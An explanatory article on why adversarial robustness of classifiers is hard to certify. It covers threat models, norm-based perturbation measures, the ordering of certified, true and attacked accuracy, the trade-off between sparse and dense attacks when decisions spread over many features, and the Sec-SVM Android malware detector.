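# Why robustness from many-feature decisions and adversarial test sets is hard to certify

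## What certifying a classifier against chosen inputs means

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as emails into spam and legitimate mail, or photographs by the kind of object they show. It uses features, which are measurable properties of the input, such as the words in a message or the brightness of a pixel. A machine-learning classifier learns from labelled examples how much each feature should count. Adversarial robustness is a classifier's ability to keep giving correct answers when someone chooses inputs to make it fail.

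A toy spam filter shows the problem. Suppose it adds up points for the words in a message and sends anything above 3 points to the spam folder. "Prize" counts 4, "free" 2 and "claim" 1, while "minutes" and "attached", which appear mostly in office mail, count minus 2 each. A message with the first three words scores 7. Its sender can lower the score to 3 by misspelling "prize" so that the filter no longer matches it, or by leaving the sales pitch alone and adding "minutes" and "attached" at the bottom. Either version reaches the inbox with its pitch still readable. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, describe both tricks, obfuscating "bad" words and adding "good" ones, as standard practice among spammers. An early paper on the problem, *"In vivo" spam filtering*, also mentions spammers who added common English words and nonsense words to their mail.

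Designers commonly respond in one of two ways. The first is to make the decision rest on many features, so that no small group of them can settle the outcome. If no word had counted for more than one point, the same sender would have needed at least four changes. The second is to try the filter on an adversarial test set, a fixed collection of inputs that somebody selected, wrote or generated because they fool some model. People build such sets because ordinary accuracy, the share of right answers on a random sample, is poor evidence about chosen inputs. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of hitting a failure, but an attacker does not draw inputs at random and may need only one failure.

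Research on these attacks started with spam. In 2004 Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen edits could get a message past a linear filter, which adds up weighted features as the toy filter does. For some years many researchers hoped that nonlinear classifiers would hold up better. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov attacked a nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files and found that their most aggressive strategy worked on only 0.025% of the files. Biggio and colleagues then succeeded with an attack designed for nonlinear classifiers, which followed the gradient, the direction in which small changes to the features move the classifier's output fastest. Šrndić and Laskov later used this attack to show that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable too. According to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's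 terminology guide by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, Szegedy and colleagues independently found the same weakness in image classifiers, also in 2013, using altered photographs that looked unchanged to people.

### What the attacker wants, knows and can change

No classifier is robust against an attacker who can do anything. A spammer who can rewrite the whole message can send an ordinary business letter, which the filter should let through. A claim of robustness therefore needs a threat model, a description of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. Carlini and colleagues count the threat model as part of the defence, because without one a claim of robustness is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute.

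The attacker's goal is the simplest part. A spammer wants spam to be classified as legitimate mail and gains nothing when legitimate mail is classified as spam. In other settings, any wrong class serves the attacker's goal.

Attackers differ in how much they know about the system. A white-box attacker knows everything about it, including its training data and the design of the model. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing, but may be able to submit inputs and observe the outputs. Vassilev and colleagues call everything in between gray-box. Black-box attacks are more practical, but most evaluators assume a white-box attacker, following Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography that a defender should not rely on keeping the method secret. A classifier that withstands every white-box attacker also withstands every black-box attacker with the same ability to change the input, but the reverse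 is not true.

The perturbation set S(x) contains every changed input that the threat model allows for an original input x. For the toy filter, it might contain every message made by adding or removing up to three words from x. For images, researchers usually choose a measure of distance and let S(x) contain everything within some distance ε of x. The right answer has to be the same throughout the set, because otherwise a classifier that changes its answer might be correct to do so. This limits how large ε can sensibly be. If pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1, an attacker who may shift every pixel by up to 0.5 can turn any image into a plain grey square, as Carlini and colleagues point out, and nobody can then do better than guess the label. Some threat models allow large changes, though. An attacker can change as much of a malicious program as they like, provided that it still does its damage.

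### Four measures of size

Suppose now that the filter's features are counts of the words "prize", "minutes", "free" and "attached". The spammer deletes "prize" four times and adds "minutes" three times. The change is the vector (−4, 3, 0, 0), and researchers usually measure such a change in one of four ways.

| Measure | What it gives | Working | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | number of features changed | two entries differ from 0 | 2 |
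| L1 | total change | 4 + 3 | 7 |
| L2 | Euclidean length | √(16 + 9) | 5 |
| L∞ (L-infinity) | largest single change | the larger of 4 and 3 | 4 |

L1, L2 and L∞ all come from one formula, which Carlini and Wagner (2016) give in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* as (Σ|vᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p) for a vector v. Setting p = 1 gives L1, p = 2 gives L2, and L∞ is the limit as p goes to infinity. L0 is the number of nonzero entries in v.

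The choice matters because a change can be large by one measure and small by another. A second spammer who alters all four counts by one, say by (−1, 1, 1, 1), makes a change with L0 = 4 and L∞ = 1. A guarantee against all changes with L0 up to 2 covers the first spammer but not the second, and a guarantee for L∞ up to 1 does the reverse. A sparse attack changes a few features, each by any amount, while a dense attack changes many or all of them, each by a little. Biggio and Roli note that on images, limits on L2 or L∞ tend to produce a faint blur over the whole picture, and a limit on L1 produces scattered specks. For features that only record whether a word is present, L∞ is useless, since every possible change has size 1. None of the four measures exactly matches human judgement of similarity, as Carlini and Wagner acknowledge, though they use three of them.

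### A test, an attack and a certificate

People say that a classifier "is robust" on the strength of three quite different findings.

The weakest claim is that certain inputs did not fool the filter. Someone runs the filter on a list of altered messages and counts the errors. If the list's makers finished it before the defence existed, or ignored the defence, the list is a fixed attack set. The result covers only the messages on the list. For a filter with a vocabulary of 1,000 words, there are about 167 million ways to add or remove up to three of them, so a list of 500 variants leaves nearly all of S(x) untested.

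A search of S(x) that finds no fooling input is stronger evidence, but how strong depends on the search. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that the attacker constructs after the defence is complete, using knowledge of the defence and limited only by the threat model. The 0.025% that Šrndić and Laskov measured came from an attack suited to linear classifiers, so it was no guide to how a better-targeted attack would perform.

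Even a thorough search can miss fooling inputs that exist. The standard method for images is projected gradient descent (PGD), which shifts every pixel by a fixed step in the direction that raises the classifier's error, pulls the image back whenever it leaves the perturbation set, and repeats. In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) found that an undefended image classifier gave a wrong answer after a median of three steps, though some images need thousands. They also found that the search often returns to an image it has already visited and then repeats the same loop forever. Such a loop proves that this particular search will never succeed, but it doesn't prove that S(x) is free of fooling inputs, because a search with a different starting point or step size may take another path.

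A certificate is a proof that S(x) contains no fooling input, which is the strongest possible finding. For a simple filter, the proof can be one line of arithmetic. Suppose no word counts for more than one point either way, a message scores 7, and anything above 3 is spam. Adding or removing three words lowers the score by at most 3, to 4, which is still spam. This proves that the filter catches all 167 million variants without testing any of them. The proof holds against both white-box and black-box attackers, because knowing how the filter works can't help an attacker find a fooling input if none exists.

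Robustness is harder to certify for neural networks. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) defines local robustness at x as the condition that every x′ within distance ε of x gets the same class as x. A certifier tries to prove this and answers yes or no. It is sound if every yes is true. A complete certifier finds a fooling input whenever it answers no. For deep networks that task is NP-complete, and in practice known methods become too slow on large models. An incomplete certifier may answer no only because it ran out of time or its method of proof was too crude, so a missing certificate does not show that an attack exists. Some certifiers rely on random sampling, so a yes from them holds only with a stated probability.

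A certificate covers only one original input and one perturbation set. Carlini and colleagues contrast this with cryptography, noting that a proof about the images in a test set does not cover the next image to arrive. Mangal and colleagues list a use of certification that addresses this: an operator can run the certifier on each new input and withhold an answer when certification fails, though this adds computation for every input.

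### The order of the accuracies

All three kinds of finding end up as percentages, and under certain conditions the percentages must fall in a fixed order. Take n original inputs with known right answers. Give each input x four marks, each either 1 or 0:

- c = 1 if the classifier gets x right and a certifier proves that no change in S(x) alters the decision;
- r = 1 if the classifier is right on every member of S(x), including x itself;
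- a = 1 if it is right on x and on every altered version that any of the attacks tried has produced;
- t = 1 if it is right on the version of x in a fixed attack set.

If c is 1, then r is 1, because the decision is right at x and the proof rules out any change to it. If r is 1, then a is 1, because everything the attacks produced lies in S(x) and the classifier is right on all of S(x). If a is 1, then t is 1, because the fixed version is among the attacks tried. So c ≤ r ≤ a ≤ t for each input, and the averages over all n inputs keep the order:

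certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under the strongest attack found ≤ accuracy on the fixed attack set.

In a hypothetical test, a spam filter catches ten unaltered spam messages. A fixed attack set contains one altered version of each, and the altered message 4 gets through, so the filter scores 90%. An adaptive search then finds versions of messages 1, 2 and 3 that get through. The two attacks together have fooled the filter on four of the ten messages, which leaves 60%. Message 5 also has a variant that would get through, but nobody has found it, so the true robust accuracy is 50%. A certifier proves three messages safe, or 30%. An evaluator who knows the 30%, 60% and 90% figures can conclude only that the true robust accuracy is between 30% and 60%. A better attack can lower the upper bound, and a better proof can raise the lower bound. The 90% is also a valid upper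 bound, but it adds no information once the evaluator has the 60%.

Certified lower bounds are sometimes close to the exact robust accuracy. *Feature Partitioning for Robust Tree Ensembles and their Certification in Adversarial Scenarios* (2020) covers classifiers in which many small decision trees vote. On a breast-cancer dataset, with an attacker who could alter only one or two features, trying every possibility was feasible and gave the exact robust accuracy. The certified lower bounds came very close to it. That check is infeasible for large models and large perturbation sets, and Doldo and colleagues say evaluators must then settle for the upper bound from an attack.

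The order is guaranteed only if all four figures come from the same original inputs and every attack stays inside S(x). Published comparisons can violate these conditions. If the threat model allows three changed words and the attack changes ten, the score can drop below the true robust accuracy. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a defence claimed to be robust to changes with L2 norm up to 1.5. They write that fooling it with some other kind of change is useful research but does not break the defence.

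The "strongest attack" also has to mean the worst result for each input over all attacks tried, rather than the single attack that does best on average. Carlini and colleagues write this as the mean over inputs x of the minimum over attacks a of f(a(x)), where f can stand for 1 when the classifier is right and 0 when it is wrong. In the example, the adaptive search alone would have left the filter at 70%, and adding the fixed set's success on message 4 lowers this to 60%. Without this rule the last inequality can fail, because a weak search that fools nothing would give 100%, above the 90% on the fixed set.

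The first inequality holds only if the certificates are sound. If a certifier relies on sampling, the share of inputs it approves only approximates the certified accuracy. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) shows how to turn that share into a lower bound that holds with high probability. If accuracy under attack is below certified accuracy on the same inputs, which violates this ordering, either the attack left the perturbation set or something is wrong with the certificates.

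Attack success rates need to be converted to accuracy under attack before they are used in the comparison. Evaluators often attack only the inputs that the classifier already gets right. If it gets 90% right and the attack succeeds on half of those, accuracy under attack is 45%.

A filter's accuracy on a test set of unrelated hard inputs can't be placed in the order. Suppose people wrote a collection of strange emails that they expected filters to misclassify. None of these emails is an altered version of one of the ten originals, so none belongs to any S(x), and the steps from r to a and from a to t don't apply. A filter with a true robust accuracy of 50% on its ten messages could score 20% or 95% on the strange emails, because the two figures are averages over different inputs. To bring such a collection into the ordering, its makers would have to pair each item with an original, show that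 the threat model allows the change from the original to that item, and measure the filter's other accuracies on those same originals.

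## How spreading a decision over many features changes the attacker's cost

Capping every word at one point made the toy spam filter harder to beat because the spammer then had to change four words instead of one. That calculation assumed that an attack's difficulty depends on how many words the spammer changes. If an attacker can instead shift every feature slightly, spreading the decision over many features can make the attack easier. For linear classifiers, a short derivation gives both the number of features the first attacker must change and the size of the shift the second needs.

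### The smallest change that flips a linear decision

A linear classifier computes a score f(x) = w·x + b, where x is the list of feature values, w is the list of weights, and b is a constant. The term w·x is the sum of each value times its weight. The sign of the score decides the class. The toy filter fits this form with b = −3, so a message worth 7 points has a score of 4.

An attacker who adds a change δ to the input moves the score by w·δ and reaches the decision boundary when w·δ = −f(x). The best δ depends on how its size is limited. Under a limit on the total change (L1), the attacker should put all of it into the feature with the largest absolute weight, and a total change of c moves the score by c times that absolute weight. Under a limit on the largest single change (L∞), the attacker should change every feature by the full amount ε, each in the direction that moves the score toward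 the boundary. The score then moves by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Under a limit on Euclidean length (L2), the best direction is along w, and a change of length c moves the score by c times the L2 length of w.

All three are cases of Hölder's inequality, which says that |w·δ| is at most the size of δ in one norm times the size of w in the dual norm. The dual of Lp is Lq, where 1/p + 1/q = 1, so L1 and L∞ are each other's duals and L2 is its own. For every w some δ makes the two sides equal, which gives

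size of the smallest change that reaches the boundary = |f(x)| / (dual norm of w).

We measure a sparse attack by the number of features it changes rather than the total change, but the same reasoning works if the features are bounded. Suppose no feature can move by more than 1, as when each one records whether a word is present. Changing k features then moves the score by at most k times the largest absolute weight, so the number of features the attacker must change is at least |f(x)| divided by that weight. For the toy message under the one-point cap, that is 4/1, or four changes.

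One classifier puts a weight of 1 on a single feature, and another puts 0.1 on each of 100 features. Both weight vectors have an L2 length of 1, and the input has a score of 0.5 under both classifiers.

| | One weight of 1 | 100 weights of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest weight | 1 | 0.1 |
| Sum of absolute weights | 1 | 10 |
| Features a sparse attacker must change, each by at most 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Shift a dense attacker must apply to every feature | 0.5 | 0.05 |

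Spreading the weight makes the sparse attack five times as expensive and the dense attack ten times as cheap.

### No set of weights is best against both attackers

One line of algebra shows that this trade is unavoidable:

‖w‖₂² = Σ |wᵢ|·|wᵢ| ≤ max|wᵢ| · Σ |wᵢ|.

The squared L2 length of w is the sum of each absolute weight times itself. Replacing one factor in each term with the largest absolute weight can't make this sum smaller. So if the L2 length is 1, the largest absolute weight times the sum of the absolute weights is at least 1, and lowering the largest below 1 forces the sum of the absolute weights above 1. Setting the length to 1 only fixes the scale, which is arbitrary because doubling w and b doubles every score and every norm of w but changes no decision. For a w of any length, the same inequality implies that the L1 distance to the boundary times the L∞ distance is at most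 the square of the L2 distance.

The table puts the many-feature classifier at a disadvantage by holding the score at 0.5, because extra features that carry real information also raise the score. Suppose the right answer y is +1 or −1, feature i averages mᵢ·y with mᵢ positive, no weight is negative, and b is 0. An input with average feature values then has a score of size Σwᵢmᵢ. To bring that score to zero, the dense attacker must shift every feature by Σwᵢmᵢ / Σwᵢ, the weighted average of the strengths mᵢ. A new feature raises this average only if it is stronger than the current average. The attacker with a limit on total change needs a total change of Σwᵢmᵢ / max wᵢ, which any added informative feature raises, provided that its weight does not exceed the current maximum.

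With 100 equally strong, equally weighted features, the dense attacker needs exactly the same size of perturbation as with a single such feature, while the other attacker needs a perturbation 100 times as large. Spreading the decision reduces robustness to dense attacks only when it brings in weaker features. This usually happens, because designers tend to start with the strongest features they have.

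A designer can train a classifier against either attacker. Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017), in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, draw on a result by Xu and colleagues about support vector machines, a common kind of linear classifier. Under mild conditions, training one against worst-case changes to its training data is equivalent to ordinary training plus a penalty on the dual norm of the weights. For changes measured in L1, the penalty is on the largest absolute weight, which tends to make all the weights equal in size. For L∞ changes, it is on the sum of the weights' absolute values, which sets many weights to zero. *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness* (2018) also links sparse weights to robustness against L∞ attacks on linear classifiers, but finds that dense weights can be nearly optimal against L2 attacks, under some assumptions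 about the data. Marzi, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Sparsity-based Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Linear Classifiers*, instead sparsified the input to a linear classifier and showed, by analysis and on the MNIST handwritten digits, that this helps against L∞ attacks.

### Ten thousand weak features and one strong one

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues built a model in which the weak features predict the right answer very well in ordinary use but are useless under attack. The right answer y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. Each weak feature follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1.

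With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, any one feature has the right sign only about 51% of the time. But their average has a standard deviation of 1/√10,000 = 0.01, so its mean of 0.03 is three standard deviations from zero on the correct side, and its sign is right about 99.9% of the time. A classifier trained for accuracy will therefore rely more on the average than on the strong feature.

If an attacker shifts each weak feature by 0.06 toward the wrong answer, the mean of the average moves from 0.03 to −0.03, and the average is now wrong about 99.9% of the time. The shift is small compared with each weak feature's random spread of 1. The same shift moves the strong feature from 1 to 0.94 at worst, which doesn't change its sign, so it's still right 95% of the time.

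Combining the features more cleverly would not avoid this, because after the shift the weak features have exactly the distribution they would have if the answer were the opposite one. Without an attack, the strong feature and the weak ones disagree in about 5% of cases and the weak features are nearly always right, so a very accurate classifier must follow them. Under attack, they disagree in about 95% of cases and following the weak features is wrong. Each percentage point of robust accuracy gained by following the strong feature lowers ordinary accuracy by at least 1/19 of a point, because 95/5 = 19. Tsipras and colleagues prove a general bound, which implies that when the strong feature is right 95% of the time, a classifier with ordinary accuracy of at least 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most 19δ. At 99% ordinary accuracy, robust accuracy is at most 19%. More training data can't raise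 this limit, because the bound holds even for a classifier built using the true distribution.

For an attacker with a limit on total change, the strong feature is easier to attack than the weak ones. A total change of 2 turns it from +1 into −1, while cancelling the 10,000 weak features, which add up to about 300 on a typical input, takes changes totalling about 300. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that no classifier for this model can resist both attackers. Any classifier's error rate, averaged over the two attacks, is at least one half, which is no better than always giving the same answer.

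The proof uses two attacks that make inputs with different answers look alike. One always reverses the strong feature on inputs whose answer is +1, and the other shifts all the weak features on inputs whose answer is −1. In both groups, the strong feature is then −1 95% of the time and the weak features have the distribution normally seen when the answer is +1. The two groups have the same distribution, so a classifier that gets more of one right must get more of the other wrong.

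### Useful patterns that people cannot see

The weak features in this model are invented, but Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues claimed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that real photographs contain something similar. They define a feature as any function f from inputs to numbers, scaled to mean 0 and variance 1. A feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive, and robust if that average stays positive when an attacker makes the worst allowed change to every input. A useful feature that is not robust helps ordinary accuracy, but an attacker can reverse its relation to the answer.

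To test whether such features exist, they built a training set of deliberately mislabelled pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. For each training photograph, they picked a target class and used projected gradient descent to alter the image until an ordinary network assigned it to that class. They limited the change to an L2 distance of 0.5, which kept it almost invisible, and gave the image the target's label. A picture that still looked like a dog to a person might now be labelled "cat". They then trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on the original test set, with unaltered photographs and correct labels.

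| How the training labels were chosen | Accuracy on the original CIFAR-10 test |
|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% |
| Target class picked at random | 63.3% |
| Target class always the next one in the list | 43.7% |

Guessing would score 10%. The 43.7% result is the more informative one. When the target is random, a little information about it may leak into the visible content of the image, and Ilyas and colleagues cite work by Goh that found a small effect. But when every dog gets the label of the next class, the visible content points to the wrong answer on the test and can only lower the score, so the accuracy must have come from patterns that the nearly invisible changes added. On a version of ImageNet, a larger photograph collection, reduced to nine broad classes, the two scores were 87.9% and 64.4%.

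They also repeated the next-class experiment using an adversarially trained network to produce the altered images. The network trained on those images scored 5.8% on the original test, but 65.5% when they shifted the test labels by one class in the same way. It had learned the shifted labels from the visible content, presumably because the small changes no longer contained much else to learn from.

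This accounts for some attacks but not all. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment and got similar results. They then looked for "adversarial bugs", attacks that exploit a quirk of one network, by checking whether an altered image also changed the outputs of four networks trained the same way from different random starting points. At small attack sizes, a substantial share of the successful attacks barely affected the other networks. At larger sizes, most did affect them, as expected if the attacks changed patterns that all the networks use. After random flips, crops and small rotations, ordinary attacked images kept their false class about 95% of the time, while about 86% of images built to fool only one network went back to the correct class.

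The relabelling result matters more for the many-feature question than the disagreement over bugs does. A classifier trained only for accuracy uses any predictive pattern it finds, including patterns that a slight change to the input can reverse. It can therefore rely on many features without anyone having assessed whether an attacker could change them.

### Training against dense attacks removes weak features

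Tsipras and colleagues show why a linear classifier trained to withstand dense attacks stops using weak features. In their model, adversarial training against L∞ changes of size ε is equivalent to ordinary training with ε times the sum of the absolute weights added inside the loss for each example. Each unit of weight on a weak feature with mean η adds η to the classifier's average margin, but the attack subtracts ε. Once ε reaches 2η, the best classifier gives every weak feature a weight of zero and relies on the strong one, which gives 95% accuracy with or without an attack.

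In an experiment on telling handwritten fives from sevens, an ordinary linear classifier used even pixels that were barely related to the answer, while an adversarially trained one used only a few strongly related pixels. An ordinary classifier trained on only a few of the most strongly related pixels was more robust than the adversarially trained one.

Chalasani, Sadagopan and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Learning and Explainability in Structured Datasets*, found the same concentration at a much larger scale when they trained logistic regression, a linear model that outputs a probability, on advertising data with around 100,000 features. Under their theory, which assumes an idealised source of data, L∞ adversarial training tends to shrink the weight of any feature whose correlation with the answer is below ε and to enlarge the weight of a feature whose correlation is well above it.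 With ε = 0.01, adversarial training cut the number of significant weights by a factor of 20 on some of the datasets, while the model ranked unaltered test cases almost as well as before. An ordinary penalty on the sum of the weights made the ranking much worse when it was strong enough to remove as many features.

Chalasani and colleagues mainly wanted to make models easier to explain, rather than more robust. Their result shows which features L∞ training discards, but not whether the smaller model would resist an attacker who changes a few features by a lot. The norm-product bound gives reason to expect that it would be more vulnerable to that attacker.

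### The dispute over feature selection

Feature selection keeps a subset of the available features and discards the rest, usually to make a model simpler or faster. Researchers have disagreed for years about whether it makes classifiers easier to attack. In *Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks through Embedded Feature Selection*, Bao, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018) describe two earlier papers, by Biggio and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues, which concluded that it does, and set out to disprove that conclusion. Both earlier papers had measured how many modifications an attacker needs, and found that the attacker needs fewer against smaller models.

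In one experiment, logistic regression models were trained to tell handwritten sevens from nines, with a penalty on the sum of the weights to remove pixels, and the smallest successful attack was found for each model size. Attacking the model with all 784 pixels took about three times as much total change (L1) as attacking the model with only 10. The L2 change needed was roughly the same at every size except the smallest, where it was lower. But the 10-pixel model withstood an L∞ change about ten times as large as the 784-pixel model did.

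These measurements do not contradict the earlier papers. More features helped against an attacker with a limit on total change and hurt against one with a limit on the change to each feature, just as the dual-norm formula predicts. The disagreement comes from what Bao and colleagues did next. They argued that models of different sizes need a relative measure, and divided the L1 distance by the number of features and the L2 distance by its square root. On that scale the 10-pixel model looked better against every attack, by factors of 4, 7 and 10 for L1, L2 and L∞. (The factor of 4 doesn't fit the raw L1 result. A third of the total change over 78 times fewer pixels is about 26 times as much per pixel.)

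Whether to divide the number of changed features by the total depends on what limits the attacker. A spammer who must change five words does the same work whether the filter knows 100 words or 10,000, so the raw count is the right measure for that attacker. The relative measure makes sense if the defender looks for inputs with unusual feature values, because a change concentrated in a few features stands out more. Bao and colleagues found evidence for this when they removed features and the statistical difference between attacked and unaltered inputs grew. But this difference only helps a defender who runs a detector, and they cite work by Carlini and Wagner showing that attackers can defeat most detectors by designing attacks against them.

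Their overall security score averages the three relative distances. The 10-pixel model scored five times as high as the full one, but its accuracy was about 4.5% lower. A real attacker will use whichever kind of change is easiest, so an average over norms is a poor guide to how secure a model is in practice.

Bao and colleagues make a stronger case about features that carry no information. In a made-up example with ten points per class, one feature separated the classes and the other was pure noise. Training on both tilted the boundary to fit chance patterns in the noise, which gave the attacker an extra direction to push in. In the formula, a useless feature adds to the sum of the weights without adding to the typical score, so removing it helps against dense attacks. Removing it also doesn't make sparse attacks easier, unless the remaining weights grow.

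### When "use more features" is good advice

Spreading a decision over many features is good advice when each additional feature the attacker has to change makes the attack harder or less useful. Each word a spammer changes, for example, makes the pitch less readable. But someone who submits an image file can alter all its pixels as easily as one, and cares only about keeping the change faint. The bounded-weight detector for Android malware in the next section is meant for attackers like the spammer.

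Robustness also depends on how far the attacker can move a feature compared with how much that feature differs between the classes. In the Tsipras model, the weak features fail because the attacker can shift each one by 0.06 and their means are only 0.03 from zero. If the limit were 0.01, the average would still be right about 97.7% of the time, and using all 10,000 would remain the better choice. This kind of dense attack does not exist for a filter that only checks which words are present.

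Counting features overstates the attacker's effort if one action changes many of them. A spammer who pastes in a paragraph from an office email adds dozens of innocent words at once. The attacker may be unable to change some other features, or may be able to change them in only one direction. Bao and colleagues suggest using these limits in malware detection by removing only the features that indicate harmless software, since an attacker gains from imitating those.

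### What carries over to deep networks

A deep network has no single weight vector, but for a small change δ its score changes by roughly ∇f(x)·δ, where ∇f(x) is the gradient at the input. If we replace w with this gradient, the smallest successful change has an estimated size of |f(x)| divided by the dual norm of the gradient. This estimate can be wrong because the gradient can change between the input and the decision boundary. A guarantee would require a bound on the gradient over the whole perturbation set.

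The conflict between defending against different attacks also appears in networks, though nobody has proved that it must. Tramèr and Boneh trained image networks on several kinds of attack at once, using the most damaging one for each image. These networks usually made 5–10% more errors than networks trained and tested on a single kind. The worst case was MNIST with L1, L2 and L∞ attacks together, where accuracy was only 52% under attacks that do not use gradients. Gradient masking caused part of that failure, so the result doesn't measure the conflict alone. Tramèr and Boneh also caution that the data in their proof are much simpler than real data, and that the proof doesn't necessarily mean fooling inputs are inevitable in practice.

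Against a linear classifier, an attacker who splits the budget equally between an L1 change and an L∞ change moves the score by the average of what the two full attacks would achieve, so mixing is never better than choosing the stronger one. This prediction also held up on CIFAR-10, where the networks were about as robust to such mixtures as to an attacker who could choose either attack. Mixing L∞ noise with small rotations did make a stronger attack, both in theory and on trained networks.

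Spreading a decision over many features can force an attacker to make many changes to fool a linear spam filter, but this doesn't carry over to image networks. In the spam filter, each weight belongs to one word, and the attacker has to change words. The last layer of an image network also adds up weighted features, but these are learned patterns that each depend on many pixels, and one pixel can affect many patterns. Even if the last layer's weights are spread evenly over a thousand patterns, an attacker might change most of the patterns' values at once by altering a few pixels or making a faint change across the whole image.

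## Even feature weights in spam and malware detection

Researchers first tried to even out the weights of linear classifiers in spam filtering. In 2009 Kołcz and Teo published a way to reweight features so that a classifier is harder to evade. In 2010 Biggio, Fumera and Roli averaged many linear classifiers for the same purpose.

In the averaging method, each classifier trains on a random sample of the messages and a random subset of the words. Some of the subsets leave out a strongly predictive word such as "prize", so the classifiers trained on them rely on other words. Averaging the outputs of linear classifiers gives the same result as one linear classifier with the averaged weights, so the filter is as fast as an ordinary one. If "prize" has a weight of 4 in half of the classifiers and is missing from the other half, its final weight is 2.

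In *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017) regard both methods as heuristics based on the intuition that even weights force an attacker to make more changes. Their own detector, Sec-SVM, limits every weight during training.

### A limit on every weight

Sec-SVM is a modified version of Drebin, an Android malware detector. Without running the app, Drebin examines its code and its manifest, the file that lists the app's components and the permissions it requests. Each feature is 1 if a particular item is present, such as a permission, a network address or a call to a sensitive system function, and 0 if it is absent. A support vector machine (SVM) gives each feature a weight, and Drebin labels the app as malware if the score f(x) = w·x + b is 0 or more.

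An ordinary SVM chooses the weights and b to minimise

½ Σ wₖ² + C Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ f(xᵢ)),

where yᵢ is +1 for a malicious training app and −1 for a harmless one. The first sum keeps the weights small. The second penalises every app whose score is on the wrong side of zero, or on the right side by less than 1, and C sets the balance between the two. Sec-SVM minimises the same quantity under one extra condition:

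lₖ ≤ wₖ ≤ uₖ for every feature k.

If ordinary training would give a permission a weight of 2.5 but the weight's upper limit is 0.5, the detector has to rely more on other features. Training proceeds in small steps as usual, and whenever a weight leaves its allowed range, the algorithm moves it back to the nearest limit. The problem stays convex, so training can't get stuck in a solution that is only locally best.

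The weight limits can differ between features, so a designer could allow larger weights on features that are hard to manipulate. Demontis and colleagues used the same pair of limits for all features, and they doubt that anyone can easily tell which ones are hard to manipulate.

They justify the limits by defining the detector's sensitivity as the drop in score divided by the size of the change:

(f(x) − f(x′)) / ‖x − x′‖ = w·(x − x′) / ‖x − x′‖.

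For features that are 0 or 1, the size of an attack is K, the number of features changed. By the same dual-norm argument for a sparse attacker, the drop in score per change is at most the average of the K largest absolute weights, which is at most the largest absolute weight. If four features have absolute weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, one change can lower the score by 0.7, and two can lower it by 0.8, or 0.4 each. If the absolute weights of d features add up to 1, the most that a single change can lower the score ranges from 1/d, when the weights are equal, to 1, when one feature has all the weight. Limiting the weights helps only if the other features carry enough evidence that a typical malicious app's score shrinks proportionally less than the largest weight.

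To choose the limits, Demontis and colleagues tried upper limits of 0.1, 0.5 and 1 with lower limits of −0.1, −0.5 and −1, which makes nine pairs. They repeatedly trained on four fifths of the training data, tested on the remaining fifth, and kept the pair with the highest value of

A + λS.

A is the detection rate (the share of malicious apps caught) when the detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless apps. S is the average detection rate as a simulated attacker with complete knowledge of the detector changes more and more features. λ was set to 0.01 to protect ordinary detection, so a gain of 50 percentage points in S counted for no more than a gain of half a point in A.

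The final upper limit on feature weights was larger in magnitude than the lower limit, so a sign of malware could count for more than a sign of harmlessness. This helps the defender because an attacker can usually add harmless-looking features to an app more easily than remove suspicious ones without breaking it. The simulated attacker mostly removed features against Sec-SVM but mostly added them against the other detectors.

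### Two changes against fifteen

The main test used 121,329 benign and 5,615 malicious apps. The labels came from VirusTotal, which runs many antivirus scanners on a file. An app counted as malicious if at least five scanners flagged it and as benign if none did. Demontis and colleagues repeated the experiment ten times, each time training on 30,000 randomly chosen apps. Drebin extracts more than a million features from this collection, and Demontis and colleagues kept the 10,000 whose frequency differed most between malicious and benign apps.

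Without an attack, the averaged classifier caught over 96% of the malware at a 1% false-positive rate, and the ordinary detector and Sec-SVM caught slightly less. The largest absolute weight was about 2.5 in the ordinary detector, 1 in the averaged classifier and 0.5 in Sec-SVM. An attacker with full knowledge cut the ordinary detector's detection rate to 60% by changing two features per app. The same drop took fifteen changes per app against Sec-SVM. Demontis and colleagues call this an improvement of about ten times, although fifteen changes is 7.5 times two.

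They also tested all the detectors on malware altered by a commercial obfuscation tool, and the detection rate never fell below 90%. The tool was designed to protect legitimate apps from copying, not to evade Drebin. Some of the malware came from another collection, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Even so, the ordinary detector still caught most of the malware after the tool had rewritten large parts of the code, but failed after two well-chosen changes.

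An attacker who didn't know the weights could train a substitute detector on other apps and attack that instead. Demontis and colleagues concede that Sec-SVM may perform unsatisfactorily against both this attacker and the one with full knowledge. They suggest retraining often and varying the training data so attackers can't learn enough about the current detector. This may help in practice, but it doesn't guarantee robustness against the white-box attacker that evaluators usually assume.

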